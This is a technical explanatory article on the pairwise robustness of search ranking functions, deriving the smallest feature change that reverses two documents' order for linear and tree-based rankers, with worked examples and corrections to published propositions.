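# Pairwise robustness of ranking functions: the smallest change that reverses the order of two documents

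## Ranking functions and the robustness of a single score

A search engine answers a query by giving each document a score that estimates its relevance, then sorting the documents by score. The function that computes the scores is a ranking function, and its robustness is the extent to which the order survives small changes to the documents. One measure of this is pairwise robustness, the size of the smallest change to the lower-ranked of two documents that lifts it above the other. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) introduced the measure in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, to their knowledge the first formal study of how ranking functions respond to manipulated documents. They began with a simpler measure, pointwise robustness, which concerns the score of one document at a time. It fails for linear ranking functions in a way that shows why a measure over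 pairs is necessary.

### From documents to scores

In learning to rank, engineers fit the ranking function to examples instead of writing a formula by hand, as they once did. The function usually takes as input a feature vector, a list of m numbers computed from the document and the query. One number might record how often the query's words occur in the text. Goren and colleagues used 26 features in their experiments, including a quality score between 0 and 100. Because the features depend on the query, the same document has a different vector for each query. For a fixed query, we write d for a document's vector and f(d) for its score, and sort the documents by f(d) to get the ranking. A fixed rule, such as the order of document identifiers, settles ties.

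The training examples are queries with documents that human judges have labelled by relevance. Many methods learn from pairs of these documents. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes an early method, RankNet. The function scores two documents with different labels, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first belongs above the second. Training then adjusts the function wherever that probability disagrees with the labels. The pairs matter only in training. Afterwards, the function computes each score from one vector alone, so changing one document's vector affects only that document's score.

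Three kinds of ranking function recur in work on robustness. RankSVM is linear. Its score is

f(d) = w·d + b,

where w holds one weight per feature, w·d is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant that shifts all scores equally and so never affects the order. For each training pair in which document i is more relevant than document j, RankSVM incurs the loss max(0, 1 − (f(dᵢ) − f(dⱼ))). The loss vanishes only when the better document leads by at least 1, which is the margin. A penalty on the length of w completes the objective. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* traces the method to work by Herbrich and colleagues in 2000 and by Joachims in 2002. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, was trying to avoid the cost of expert relevance judgments, and trained on the logs of what users clicked.

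LambdaMART scores a document by summing the outputs of many regression trees. At each branching, a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the document left or right, and it outputs the number stored in the leaf the document reaches. Training again works on pairs. Burges explains that each pair pushes its two documents apart with a force proportional to how much NDCG would change if they swapped places. NDCG is a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top positions. An ensemble of LambdaMART rankers won the main track of Yahoo's learning-to-rank competition in 2010, and the default ranking objective in XGBoost, an open-source library for boosted trees, still builds on the method.

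A neural ranker works on the text of the query and the document and needs no hand-made features. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) distinguishes neural rankers that compare the words of the two texts from those that compare learned representations of their meaning, usually using a pre-trained language model. Some rankers combine both approaches.

To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. Suppose that a document's vector moves from d to d + v. The vector v is the perturbation, and its size is its Euclidean norm:

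‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ²).

Under the Euclidean norm, raising one feature by 3 and another by 4 is a perturbation of size 5. The norm treats a unit of every feature alike, so without rescaling, a one-point change in a quality score that runs to 100 counts as much as a one-point change in a feature that never exceeds 1. The norm also measures how far the feature vector moves, which is only loosely related to the work of editing a page. One added sentence can shift several features together, and Goren and colleagues observe that the vector can move while the text stays the same, for instance when other sites change their links to the page.

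### Why small changes matter

Many changes to Web documents are deliberate. Users attend mostly to the top results, and for queries with a commercial intent that attention brings money, so publishers who dislike their position edit their pages to improve it. Kurland and Tennenholtz divide this practice, called search engine optimization, into illegitimate "black hat" forms, of which spam is the main example, and legitimate "white hat" edits. Adding a few of the query's words throughout the text is often enough to inflate a relevance estimate without turning the page into spam, so a spam filter is not a complete defence.

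Edits of this sort can harm searchers even when every page remains decent. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, give the example of a page with several sections, some of which contain information found nowhere else. Its publisher cares about queries that match the other sections, but the page ranks low for them. The publisher may delete the unique sections to make the page more focused, and people looking for that information lose access to it. Publishers have the same incentives when the ranker is neural, and *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) includes resistance to manipulated documents among the properties on which a neural ranker should be judged.

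Goren and colleagues give two reasons why a ranking should stay stable when a page changes slightly. The first is that users may come to distrust a ranking that changes quickly for no visible reason. The second is the cluster hypothesis, a premise of information retrieval that van Rijsbergen stated in 1979 as "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". If it holds, similar documents should get similar scores. The versions of a page before and after a small edit are very similar, so their scores should be nearly the same. From this, Goren and colleagues conclude that the ranking should not change much either.

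The last step, from similar scores to a similar order, is weaker than the ones before it, because two documents may have scores so close that a tiny change swaps them. Kurland and Tennenholtz similarly note that a highly effective ranking can be quite unstable if its documents' scores are very close together. The cluster hypothesis is therefore a good reason to want scores that change slowly, but only an indirect reason to want a stable order. Goren and colleagues study whether the order changes at all, not whether a change makes the results better or worse for the searcher.

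### The smallest change that alters a classification

The formal idea came from research on classifiers, functions that assign an input to one of several classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign a different, chosen label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. For every network and sample image they studied, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

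Random noise is far less effective than a deliberately chosen perturbation. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel to make a small network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. The smallest perturbation therefore describes the worst case, in which an adversary has full knowledge of the function, and it can be very small even when ordinary noise has little effect on the function.

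Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave the idea the form that later work on ranking adapted. Let a classifier with two classes decide by the sign of f(x). Its robustness at the point x is

Δ(x; f) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x)·f(x + r) ≤ 0,

the norm of the smallest perturbation that flips the sign or brings f exactly to zero. The robustness of the classifier as a whole is the average of Δ over the data. The true labels play no part in this: a classifier can be robust and wrong, and one that puts everything in the same class is perfectly robust.

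For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest perturbation has a simple formula. Take a point with f(x) > 0. To reach zero, the perturbation must satisfy w·r ≤ −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r can never fall below −‖w‖‖r‖, so ‖r‖ must be at least f(x)/‖w‖. The vector r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖², which points straight back along w, achieves exactly this length. Hence

Δ(x; f) = |f(x)|/‖w‖,

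which is the ordinary distance from x to the boundary where f is zero. With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 20, the distance is 20/5 = 4.

This number differs between classifiers, even between linear ones. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the digits with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, and the average distortion needed to make them misclassify images rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14. The test error also rose, from 7.4 percent for the first classifier to 20 percent for the last. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard tested classifiers that tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, and measured an average robustness of 0.08 for a linear classifier and 0.32 for the most robust nonlinear one they tried. For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72.

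Classification resembles ranking more closely when there are more than two classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, consider a function that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The smallest perturbation is then the smallest one that makes another class score at least as high as the original top class. Their analysis compares the top class with each other class separately and takes the minimum perturbation over these pairs. The order of two documents also depends on which of two scores is higher. But a classifier computes all its scores from one input, so perturbing that input can change all of them, whereas a ranking function scores each document separately, so editing one document changes only that document's score.

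### Pointwise robustness and its collapse

A ranking function has no classes, so something else must take the place of the changed label. Goren and colleagues first put a raised score there. The pointwise robustness of f for a document d and a query q is

ρ_point(f; d, q) = min ‖v‖ such that f(d + v) > f(d),

the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the document's own score. For the query as a whole, it is the expected value of this quantity over documents drawn from some chosen distribution. Goren and colleagues count only increases, to keep the definitions and the analysis simple, and note that this costs no generality.

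For linear functions the measure collapses. Goren and colleagues prove that the pointwise robustness of a linear ranking function is at most ε for every positive number ε, however small. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Since f(d + v) − f(d) = w·v, the score rises exactly when w·v > 0. The document's present features and the constant b drop out.
2. Choose a feature i with a positive weight wᵢ. (If all the nonzero weights are negative, choose one of those and lower the feature instead of raising it.)
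3. Let v add ε to feature i and leave every other feature alone. Then w·v = wᵢε, which is positive, and ‖v‖ = ε.
4. So a perturbation of size ε raises the score, for any document and any ε. Because the bound holds for each document, it also holds for the average over documents.

Strictly speaking, the minimum in the definition does not exist. A perturbation of size zero does not change the score, and for any perturbation that raises the score, a smaller one also raises it. The correct value is therefore the greatest lower bound, which is zero. The only exception is a function whose weights are all zero, since it gives every document the same score and no perturbation can raise that score.

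Measuring the distance to the boundary works for linear classifiers because the boundary lies where f is zero, and a typical input is some distance from it. In pointwise robustness, the threshold is the document's own current score, so the unperturbed document is already on the boundary and its distance is zero by construction.

Pointwise robustness is above zero only when no nearby vector scores higher, which means the document already sits at a local peak or on a flat stretch of f. Any smooth function with a nonzero slope at d, linear or not, therefore has zero robustness there, because a short step uphill raises the score. LambdaMART generally has robustness above zero because its score is constant between thresholds. As Goren and colleagues point out, many changes to a feature vector leave the output of such trees unchanged. The measure can therefore distinguish a function with steps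 from one with a slope, but it indicates little about how well the function's rankings hold up.

Pointwise robustness does not distinguish between linear rankers. It is zero for a trained RankSVM, for the same function with every weight multiplied by a thousand, and for a function with random weights. These functions differ in how far a score moves under a perturbation of a given size, which is measured by a separate quantity, the stability level.

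A more basic objection, which would hold even if the values were informative, is that raising a document's score need not change the order of any documents. Suppose f(d) = 2d₁ + d₂ and three documents have the vectors (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2), so their scores are 7, 5 and 2. Adding 0.01 to the first feature of the last document raises its score to 2.02. That is enough for pointwise robustness, but the document is still last, and would be even if its score rose by 2.9. If the document above it had scored 2.01 instead of 5, the same change of 0.01 would have moved it into second place. The effect of a change on the order therefore depends on the other document's score, which the definition of pointwise robustness doesn't include. Pairwise robustness requires the document's new score to exceed the other document's score instead of its own original score.

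## The smallest change that reverses a pair, and its value for linear functions

Pairwise robustness measures how far the lower of two documents has to move in feature space to overtake the other. For a fixed query q and two documents with f(d₁) ≥ f(d₂), Goren and colleagues define it as

ρ_pair(f; d₁, d₂, q) = min ‖v‖ such that f(d₂ + v) > f(d₁).

A reversal is a perturbation v of the lower document, d₂, that raises its score above the current score of the higher document, d₁. A large ρ_pair means that only a large perturbation can reverse the pair. The formula doesn't use relevance labels, so a pair that the function orders wrongly can be as robust as one it orders correctly.

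### Conventions in the definition

Only the lower-ranked document, d₂, changes, so f(d₁) is a fixed threshold. Pairwise robustness is therefore the shortest distance from d₂ to the region of feature space where f exceeds f(d₁). If the two documents are the same, the threshold is d₂'s own score, and the definition reduces to pointwise robustness. If they differ, any change that lifts d₂ above d₁ also raises d₂'s score, so pairwise robustness is at least as large as the pointwise robustness of d₂.

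Because the inequality is strict, the minimum does not exist for a continuous f, as with pointwise robustness. "Min" therefore has to mean the infimum, or greatest lower bound. The distinction usually doesn't matter, but it does for two of the propositions that Goren and colleagues prove about linear functions.

Requiring d₂ to score strictly higher than d₁ also ensures that the pair is reversed however ties are settled. A tie reverses the pair only if the fixed rule for settling ties favours d₂. For a linear function, the infimum is the same whether or not a tie counts as a reversal, because an arbitrarily small addition to a perturbation that produces a tie puts d₂ ahead. Two documents that tie from the start therefore have a pairwise robustness of zero under such a function.

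### The score gap divided by the length of w

For a linear function f(d) = w·d + b with at least one nonzero weight, the infimum has a simple formula that uses the score gap g = f(d₁) − f(d₂).

The lower document's new score, f(d₂) + w·v, exceeds f(d₁) exactly when w·v > g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this requires ‖v‖ > g/‖w‖, as with a linear classifier. The vector v = g·w/‖w‖², whose size is g/‖w‖, produces a tie, and any longer vector in the same direction reverses the pair.

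Hence

ρ_pair = g/‖w‖.

Goren and colleagues rely on the same inequality in their proofs but do not state this formula. The formula gives the distance from d₂ to the plane of vectors that score the same as d₁. In ranking, each higher document has its own plane, parallel to the others, whereas a two-class linear classifier has only one, its boundary.

Joachims observes that a linear function orders documents by their projections onto w, and g/‖w‖ is the distance between two such projections. Distances along a line add up, so if three documents rank in the order d₁, d₂, d₃, the robustness of the pair (d₁, d₃) is the sum of the robustness of (d₁, d₂) and that of (d₂, d₃). A linear ranking with many documents packed into a narrow range of projections must therefore contain many fragile pairs.

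Joachims defines the margin in RankSVM as the distance between the closest two projections within the target rankings, which is the smallest pairwise robustness among the training pairs. If some linear function can order all the training pairs correctly, RankSVM can require a score gap of at least 1 for each pair, so each has a robustness of at least 1/‖w‖. Real training data rarely allow this, and the guarantee doesn't cover pairs with a smaller gap or documents outside the training set.

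### A worked example

Take w = (3, 4) and b = 0, with d₁ = (2, 3) and d₂ = (3, 1). The scores are

f(d₁) = 3·2 + 4·3 = 18 and f(d₂) = 3·3 + 4·1 = 13.

The gap is 5 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the pairwise robustness is 5/5 = 1. The smallest change moves the lower document in the direction (0.6, 0.8), parallel to w. After a step of length 1, the document is at (3.6, 1.8) and scores 10.8 + 7.2 = 18, a tie. A step of length 1.01 raises its score to 18.05 and reverses the order.

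The shortest reversal increases the first feature of d₂ because that feature has a positive weight, even though the higher document, d₁, has a smaller value for it. The change therefore does not move d₂ towards d₁. Copying d₁ would require a change of length √5, about 2.24.

The value depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The score gap stays in the numerator, but the denominator becomes a different norm of w. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) briefly derives the general rule that the smallest δ satisfying a·δ = b has size |b|/‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of a·v over vectors v of size 1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the two cases needed here in a lemma on linear classifiers.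 The denominator is the L1 norm of w for distances in the maximum norm, and the maximum norm of w for distances in the L1 norm.

In the example, the smallest change that produces a tie under the maximum norm is 5/(3 + 4) = 0.714, and it raises both features by that amount. Under the L1 norm, the smallest change is 5/4 = 1.25, all in the second feature, which has the larger weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) includes a formula for the direction of the smallest change under any p-norm, from work by Melachrinoudis in 1997. As p grows, the change spreads more evenly over the features.

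The norm should match the kind of change being studied. The L1 norm suits a document's author who wants to keep the total change across all features small, and so changes only the most effective one. The maximum norm suits measurement error, where each feature may be off by up to some tolerance, independently of the others. If that tolerance is below 0.714, no combination of errors in d₂ can reverse this pair.

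An author may also be unable to change some features, such as those that depend on links from other sites. The denominator then includes only the weights of the features the author can change. If d₂'s author can edit only the first feature, the robustness is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 in all three norms. If all the editable features have zero weight, no edit reverses the pair, and its robustness is infinite.

### Moving the higher document, both documents or the query

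The definition is based on changing the lower document so that it rises, but one could instead change the higher document so that it falls. For a linear function, the smallest change has the same size either way, because lowering f(d₁) by g takes a step of length g/‖w‖ against the direction of w. In the example, moving d₁ by (−0.6, −0.8) lowers its score to 13.

For other functions the two numbers can differ, because the slope near one document may not match the slope near the other. An example is f(d) = d₁² + d₂, where the subscripts now denote the two features of a single document. Suppose the higher document is at (3, 0), scoring 9, and the lower one is at (0, 4), scoring 4. Moving the higher document to (2, 0) produces a tie, so a demotion needs a step of at most 1. The shortest promotion of the lower document has length 2.18, because f is nearly flat in the first feature around zero.

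A natural way to explain why a document ranks high is to ask what would demote it. *CREDENCE* (2023) describes a tool that finds minimal changes to a document's text that push it below a chosen rank. In recommender systems, CountER finds the smallest reduction in an item's features that would make it lose its place, and uses the reduced features as the explanation. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) shows how this can mislead. A user weights battery, comfort and price by 4, 5 and 3. Headphone A scores 42 and headphone B scores 40. By the formula for a single editable feature, a tie requires cutting A's comfort score by 2/5 = 0.4, its battery score by 0.5 or its price score by 0.67. Comfort needs the smallest cut, so the method gives comfort as the reason for A's rank, although A is less comfortable than B. The smallest change identifies the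 feature to which the score is most sensitive, even if the higher item has no advantage in that feature.

Yu's alternative changes both items by exchanging feature values between them, and the goal is to reverse the pair with the fewest exchanges. For a linear function, exchanging feature i reduces the score gap by 2wᵢ times the amount by which the higher-ranked item's value exceeds the lower-ranked item's. With positive weights, an exchange therefore helps only if the higher-ranked item has the larger value. In the numerical example above, exchanging the second feature changes the scores from 18 and 13 to 10 and 21, which reverses the pair. Exchanging the first feature instead widens the gap to 11.

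When both documents can move freely, by v₁ and v₂, a linear function reverses the pair exactly when w·(v₂ − v₁) > g. Only the difference between the two perturbations matters, so making the same change to both vectors, however large, leaves the order as it was. Goren and colleagues use this difference to bound the effect of simultaneous edits. The documents in the example pair can reach the point of reversal with the least total movement by moving in opposite directions along w. If each moves by 0.5, d₂ gains 2.5 points, d₁ loses 2.5, and their scores tie at 15.5. The two sizes add up to 1, the same as when one document moves alone. The squared sizes add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so a measure based on squares favours an even split.

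*Embedding Surgery* (Amendola, Mallia and Perego, 2026) minimizes this sum of squares to repair rankings in dense retrieval, where a neural network turns each query and each document into a vector, called an embedding, and the score is typically the inner product of the two. For a fixed query, this is a linear ranking function whose weight vector is the query's embedding, so the closed form applies exactly to changes in the document's embedding. When people's judgments, simulated clicks or another model indicate that one document belongs above another, the method computes the smallest updates that put it there and stores the new embeddings in the index. Because no smallest change puts one document strictly above another, the method requires the corrected document to lead by at least a margin ε, which the paper caps at 0.01. For a single pair, the formula above becomes (g + ε)/‖w‖ if one document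 moves, and half of that for each document if both move.

They compared three versions: one raises the more relevant document, one lowers the less relevant document, and one moves both. Moving both gave the best rankings on three of four test collections and came close to the lowering version on the fourth. With one of the embedding models they tested, the normalized size of the updates was typically below 0.05. This suggests that many reversals among the top 20 results require only small movements of the embeddings. However, the figure doesn't measure pairwise robustness directly, because expert judgments on the collection used for this measurement imposed about 38 ordering constraints per query on average, and one update to a document had to serve several of them.

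Unlike a query-specific feature vector, a document's embedding is used for every query, so an update that reverses a pair for one query could disturb the rankings for others. Amendola and colleagues tested this by applying corrections for about 56,000 queries at once. Ranking quality on those queries, measured by NDCG over the top 10 results, rose from 0.407 to 0.716. On three collections of held-out queries, it changed by at most 0.005, and no change was statistically significant.

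With embeddings, we can also ask how far the query would have to move to reverse the pair. This question has no simple form in the feature-based setting of Goren and colleagues, since a new query gives every document a new feature vector. With inner-product scores, a change r to the query vector w reverses the pair when r·(d₂ − d₁) > g, so the smallest change has size g/‖d₁ − d₂‖. If (3, 4) is the query's embedding in the example, this is 5/√5 = 2.24. Moving the query by (1, −2) to (4, 2) gives both documents a score of 14. *DeepFool* (2015) solves the equivalent problem for multiclass linear classifiers, with the classes' weight vectors in place of the documents and the input in place of the query.

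Some systems rank documents by their distance from the query instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, give the closed form for this case. Let x be the query, x⁺ the nearer document and x⁻ the farther one. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the smallest movement of x that makes x⁻ at least as near as x⁺ is

(‖x − x⁻‖² − ‖x − x⁺‖²)/(2‖x⁺ − x⁻‖),

which is the distance from x to the plane halfway between the two documents. For a query at 0 and documents at 1 and 3 on a line, it is (9 − 1)/(2·2) = 2, and the point 2 is indeed the midpoint.

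Moving the query can reverse any pair of documents with different embeddings, but it cannot always put three in a chosen order. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, point out that if three items lie on a line, no query is nearest to one end and second nearest to the other. They attacked image search by changing each pixel value of the query image by no more than a fixed limit, trying to put the top five results in a random order. On a collection of product photographs, with a limit of 4/255 and no other constraint, about 97 percent of the pairs ended up in the requested order, but the five items also fell from the top of the list to an average rank of about 974. When the attack also had to keep them near the top, about 72 percent of the pairs ended up in the requested order, compared with about half for an unaltered query.

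*Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) proposes explaining a ranking of text documents by showing users an alternative query that would place a lower document above the top one, because users can rephrase a query but cannot edit the documents.

### Rescaling the weights and rescaling the features

Doubling w in the numerical example changes the scores from 18 and 13 to 36 and 26. The gap between the scores and the length of w both double to 10, so the robustness remains 1. The same is true for any positive multiple of w. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, linear or not, also leaves the robustness unchanged, because f(d₂ + v) > f(d₁) holds after the transformation exactly when it held before. Pairwise robustness therefore depends only on how the function orders points in feature space.

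A score gap therefore measures robustness only after division by ‖w‖. A gap of 10 under one linear function and a gap of 5 under another can correspond to the same robustness. Regularization penalizes long weight vectors, but shrinking w can change the function's pairwise robustness only if the direction of w also changes.

The robustness depends on the units of the features. Suppose that the first feature is expressed in a unit one tenth as large, so that its values become 20 and 30 instead of 2 and 3. To give the same scores, its weight must fall to 0.3. The documents and their ranking are the same, but the length of w is now √(0.09 + 16) = 4.01, and the robustness rises from 1 to 1.25. With a unit ten times as large as the original, the weight becomes 30, the length of w is 30.27 and the robustness falls to 0.17.

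| Change to the example | Score gap | Length of w | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: w = (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All weights doubled: w = (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| First feature in units one tenth as large: w = (0.3, 4) | 5 | 4.01 | 1.25 |
| First feature in units ten times as large: w = (30, 4) | 5 | 30.27 | 0.17 |

Choosing units amounts to deciding how much a change in one feature counts against a change in another. One can also make this decision explicitly. If a unit of change in feature i costs cᵢ, and the size of a perturbation is √(Σ cᵢ²vᵢ²), the robustness of a linear function is

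g/√(Σ (wᵢ/cᵢ)²).

Costs of 10 and 1 in the example reproduce the value of 1.25. Ideally, the costs would reflect how hard each feature is to change on a real page, but the definition gives no way to find them. Standardizing every feature to the same spread removes the arbitrary units, but it requires assuming that a typical difference between documents is equally hard to close in every feature. Two functions can be compared fairly only if both values come from the same features in the same units.

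### The distance between the documents as an upper bound

Goren and colleagues prove two propositions about the pairwise robustness of linear functions. The propositions can be checked against the closed form, but Goren and colleagues do not do this. Both proofs contain the same slip, which comes from treating the infimum as a minimum.

Proposition 3 has two parts. The first is that for two different documents and any ε > 0, the pairwise robustness is at most ‖d₁ − d₂‖ + ε. The proof moves the lower document onto the higher one and then adds a step of size ε that raises the score. The closed form agrees and is more precise. Since g = w·(d₁ − d₂),

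ρ_pair = ‖d₁ − d₂‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line from d₂ to d₁. The cosine never exceeds 1, so the distance is an upper bound. In the numerical example the distance is 2.24, the angle is about 63 degrees and its cosine is 0.447, which gives 1 again. The bound is loose whenever the documents differ mainly in ways that the function ignores. Two pages can have very different vectors and nearly equal scores, and a tiny change then reverses them.

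In the second part of their proposition, Goren and colleagues state that the robustness of some pair is strictly greater than the distance. This cannot be right if the robustness is a number, because the first part implies that it is at most the distance plus ε for every positive ε, and hence at most the distance. Their example is d₁ = −w and d₂ = −2w, for which the gap is ‖w‖² and the robustness and the distance are both ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), both equal 5. Their proof correctly shows that all perturbations that reverse the pair are longer than the distance, but the infimum of their sizes equals the distance. Goren and colleagues introduce the proposition accurately, writing only that the robustness is "not smaller than the distance".

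Proposition 4 compares pairwise robustness with the stability level, a bound K on how much the score can change per unit of perturbation. For a linear function, the lowest such bound is ‖w‖, because a step along w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit. Goren and colleagues claim that some pair has a robustness strictly greater than the stability level, and give d₁ = 2w and d₂ = w as an example. The score gap for this pair is again ‖w‖², so its robustness is ‖w‖, which only equals the stability level.

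The claim still holds here if we use a different pair, d₁ = 3w and d₂ = w. The gap between their scores is 2‖w‖², so the robustness is 2‖w‖, twice the stability level. For w = (3, 4), the documents are (9, 12) and (3, 4), and their scores are 75 and 25. The robustness is therefore 50/5 = 10, and the stability level is 5.

The corrected proposition is less informative than it might seem. Goren and colleagues find it counterintuitive at first glance that a higher K, which means a less stable function, allows higher pairwise robustness. In their example, however, the documents are multiples of w, so a longer w also places them farther apart. If the documents stay fixed, lengthening w raises K and leaves the robustness unchanged. Comparing robustness with K also mixes units, because K is a number of score points per unit of feature change and robustness is an amount of feature change. The pair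 in the worked example has a robustness of 1 and a stability level of 5. Dividing w by 10 lowers the level to 0.5, so the robustness now exceeds it, although the ranking is the same. Goren and colleagues' conclusion that the two properties are complementary does hold, and the closed form gives a simpler reason for it. The stability level of a linear function depends only on the length of w, whereas pairwise robustness depends on the direction of w and on where the documents lie.

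### Changes that no document could produce

The infimum ranges over all vectors v with m entries, but not every point in feature space corresponds to a real document. If the features in the worked example were word counts, the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) would mean adding 0.6 of one word and 0.8 of another. The pairs in the two proofs are even less realistic, because with positive weights the vector −w would require negative counts.

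Attacks on security software face the same difficulty. Attackers often compute a perturbed feature vector first and then need a working program that has those features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this second step the inverse feature-mapping problem. A perturbed vector does not determine an object that would produce it, and any object the attacker constructs must also be valid and realistic. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for systems that compare compiled code, and notes that some feature vectors cannot be turned back into an object. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes attacks that may change features without restriction, attacks that must respect known constraints on the features, and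 attacks that alter the object directly. The definition of pairwise robustness allows unrestricted changes to the features, as in the first kind of attack.

Adding constraints to the worked example shows how much they can matter:

- If both features must change by whole numbers, the smallest reversal adds 1 to each. The lower document moves to (4, 2) and scores 20. The size of this change is √2 = 1.41, and because the possible changes are discrete, the minimum exists.
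- If the second feature cannot rise above 1.5, it can contribute only 2 of the 5 points, and the first feature must rise by 1 to supply the rest. The robustness becomes √1.25 = 1.12.
- If every edit that raises the first feature by 1 also lowers the second by 0.5, each such edit gains only 3 − 2 = 1 point. Five of them are necessary to draw level, and the robustness is 5.59.

In all three cases the value is higher than the unrestricted value of 1. Constraints can never reduce the value, because removing candidates from a set cannot lower its infimum. The closed form is therefore a lower bound on how far any real edit must move the feature vector to reverse the pair. The third case suggests that this bound can be far too low when features change together, as they usually do in text. For instance, adding more of the query's words to a page makes it longer, which changes every feature that depends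 on length.

A pair with high robustness in feature space can still be easy to reverse by editing a document, because the distance the vector moves is only loosely related to the effort of editing. A pair with low robustness may be safe if the only small changes that would reverse it produce vectors that no document has. Goren and colleagues state that they study perturbations of feature vectors, not edits to documents. Their definition is therefore better suited to comparing functions on the same vectors than to predicting what an author could achieve.

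How serious the problem is depends on who makes the change. It does not arise for Amendola and colleagues, who write the new embedding directly into the index and so need no text that produces it. It is mild for images, where an attacker can alter pixel values almost continuously. It is most serious for an author who can change only words.

One way around this problem is to measure changes in the documents themselves. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives such a result for systems that encode queries and objects separately. Suppose the encoders separate relevant from irrelevant objects with a margin m, and a change of size s in the input moves its embedding by at most L·s. Then any change to a query smaller than m/L preserves perfect retrieval, and the same holds for small changes to the objects. This ratio resembles the score gap divided by ‖w‖, but it measures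 changes to the original query or object, in whatever metric one chooses, so it covers only changes that someone could actually make. However, m/L is only a lower bound on the smallest change that breaks perfect retrieval, because an encoder may never change as fast as L allows near the document in question. The corresponding bound for a linear function is exact, because a step along w produces the greatest possible change in score for its size.

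## The smallest reversal in tree-based ranking functions

LambdaMART and other sums of regression trees have no weight vector, so the formula g/‖w‖ does not apply to them. Because each split tests a single feature, the feature vectors that reach a leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. Together, the trees divide feature space into smaller boxes, and their total score is constant within each. A perturbation can change the score only if it moves the feature vector into another box, so a long perturbation may have no effect while a much shorter one may change the score a lot.

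### An example with two splits

Suppose a function has two trees with one split each. The first tree gives a document 2 points if its first feature, x₁, exceeds 5. The second gives it 1 point if its second feature, x₂, exceeds 3. The possible scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The document d₁ = (6, 1) scores 2, and d₂ = (4, 2) scores 0.

To overtake d₁, d₂ must score 3, so it has to cross both splits. Each feature must rise by slightly more than 1. The Euclidean size of this change can be arbitrarily close to √2 ≈ 1.41 but always exceeds it, so the pairwise robustness, as an infimum, is √2. It is 1 under the maximum norm and 2 under the L1 norm. A smaller change, just over 1 in either feature, is enough to raise d₂'s score but not to overtake d₁.

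Such a step in x₁ gives d₂ a score of 2, the same as d₁. Unlike a tie under a linear function, this tie lasts until x₂ has also risen by more than 1. If the rule for ties favours d₂, users see the order change after a step of about 1 instead of 1.41.

If d₁ is at (6, 4) instead, it scores 3, the function's maximum. No perturbation of d₂ can then reverse the pair, so the pairwise robustness is infinite. Every tree ensemble has a maximum score because it has finitely many leaves, whereas a linear function with a nonzero weight has no maximum if the features can take any value.

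The table compares four pairs under the two-split function.

| Higher document | Lower document | Score gap | Distance between them | Pairwise robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | (4, 2) | 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| (5.1, 1) | (4.9, 1) | 2 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| (6, 1) | (4.99, 2.99) | 2 | 2.23 | 0.014 |
| (6, 4) | (4, 2) | 3 | 2.83 | infinite |

The score gap is a poor guide to robustness here, since pairs with the same gap of 2 have robustness values from 0.014 to 2. The distance between the two documents is an upper bound on robustness for linear functions, but not for tree-based ones. For example, (5.1, 1) and (4.9, 1) are only 0.2 apart, on either side of the split in x₁, but moving the lower-ranked document onto the higher-ranked one only produces a tie. To rank higher, it must also cross the split in x₂, which is 2 away.

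A pair can also be reversible by promoting the lower document but not by demoting the higher one. In the first pair, no perturbation of d₁ puts it below d₂, because d₂ already has the lowest possible score.

### The higher document's score as a classifier's threshold

If d₁ is fixed, its score is a constant, t = f(d₁). We can then define a classifier that classifies documents by whether their score exceeds t. The smallest reversal is the smallest perturbation that changes the class of d₂. Subtracting t from f is the same as adding a tree with a single leaf of value −t, so f − t is also a tree ensemble, with its classification threshold at zero. Methods that find the smallest adversarial perturbation for a boosted-tree classifier therefore also find the smallest reversal of a pair.

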